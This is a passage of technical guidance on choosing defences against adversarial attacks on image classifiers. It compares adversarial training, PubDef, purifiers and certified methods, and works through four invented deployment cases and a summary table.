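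Minimising expected loss makes sense when the team can estimate the attack rate and the mix of attackers. A more cautious approach is to plan for the worst case, judging each defence by the most damaging attacker on the team's list. On CIFAR-10, PubDef leads adversarial training by 19.8 points under transfer attacks but trails by roughly 44 points when the attacker has the weights, if the original network of Mądry and colleagues is a fair guide. The worst-case rule therefore favours adversarial training. On attacked images alone, PubDef has the higher expected accuracy unless about 31% or more of the attacks come from someone with the weights. Including clean images raises that threshold, because PubDef is also more accurate on them.

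The worst-case rule also depends on which attackers are on the list. The low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues leaves both DiffPure and an adversarially trained network with almost no accuracy, so the rule hardly distinguishes between them once that attack is included. Expected cost depends on the attack rate and the cost of each error, so the best candidate by that measure can also vary by task. A sensible compromise is to require a minimum robust accuracy against the strongest attacker the system must withstand, then choose the candidate with the lowest expected cost among those that meet it.

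### Four illustrative cases

These four cases are invented, and the choices in them are first candidates for testing.

**A public photo service** has millions of labelled photographs and lets anyone submit images without limit. Its first candidate is an adversarially trained network mixed with an ordinary one, as in MixedNUTS. The service has enough data for adversarial training, most submitted photographs are harmless, and unlimited queries make PubDef a poor fit. Given its CIFAR-10 results and $k = 100$, MixedNUTS would break even with the best ordinary network when about one image in 1,600 is attacked.

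The main doubt is whether real attackers make small pixel changes at all. The service can collect suspicious images from its logs and reproduce their alterations on photographs with known labels. If those alterations fool the mixture as often as they fool the ordinary network, the service should keep the ordinary network and train it on those alterations instead.

A clinic has 3,000 labelled scans and can train its own classifier. It has too few scans to train a robust network from scratch or to build a reliable generator, so it should first try fine-tuning a network already adversarially trained on everyday photographs, using attacked scans. However, features learned from everyday photographs may not be good enough to find rare lesions.

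The deciding test uses scans from patients who are not in the training set. Suppose it includes 60 clean scans with lesions, and the ordinary network finds nine that the robust network misses, while the robust network finds one that the ordinary network misses. If the two networks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The clinic should then keep the ordinary network and use digital signatures to protect files sent from the scanner to the classifier.

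A factory uses a fixed camera to take 32 × 32 colour images of parts, and a customer demands proof that small changes to an image cannot change its label. The first candidate is randomised smoothing around a network trained on noisy images. The images are small enough for an L2 certificate to cover a useful pixel change, and the fixed viewpoint may make the classes easier to tell apart than those of CIFAR-10. But the proof does not cover a sticker on a part or a large change in lighting.

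The certificate needs an L2 radius of 0.87 to cover a change of 4/255 in every pixel value. The factory should measure certified accuracy at that radius on its own images, using the network version that runs on the camera. If smoothing certifies too few images or takes too long, the next candidate is a Lipschitz-bounded network, which needs only one pass per image. If that network also falls short, the factory can let the camera abstain on uncertain parts or negotiate a smaller radius.

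If a company uses a vendor's classifier and cannot change its weights, the natural first candidate is a diffusion purifier with a majority vote over several purified copies of each image, because it needs no retraining. The main doubt is that better attacks have repeatedly lowered the robust accuracy of DiffPure, a diffusion purifier. The vendor's other customers may have the same classifier, so the company shouldn't assume that attackers lack a copy.

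If the company has the weights, it should use accurate gradients to attack the purifier and classifier together. If it doesn't, it can use label-only attacks and transfer attacks from a similar network, but a good result is then weaker evidence of robustness. Replacing the vendor's classifier is better than protecting it with a purifier if a public adversarially trained network, fine-tuned on the company's images, has higher robust accuracy than the purified system and no lower clean accuracy.

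### From conditions to first candidates

| Condition | First candidate | Check before adopting it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks are rarer than the break-even rate | Ordinary network with limited queries | Attack rate in a random sample of inputs |
| The changes are random | Network trained on similar noise | Accuracy on all images, with and without noise |
| Plenty of images, and attackers may get the weights | Adversarial training, with generated images if the generator is good | Clean accuracy for each class |
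| Same, but clean accuracy is critical | Mixture of a robust and an ordinary network | Adaptive attack on the mixture |
| Secret weights and strictly limited queries | PubDef | Attacks from public models not used in training |
| Few labelled images | Fine-tuning an adversarially pretrained network | Rare classes, on new patients or sites |
| Guarantee needed, with time for many predictions | Randomised smoothing | Certified accuracy at the required radius |
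| Guarantee needed, with a fast answer | Lipschitz-bounded network | Certified accuracy at the required radius |
| Classifier cannot be retrained | Purifier with a majority vote | Attack through the whole system, and prediction time |
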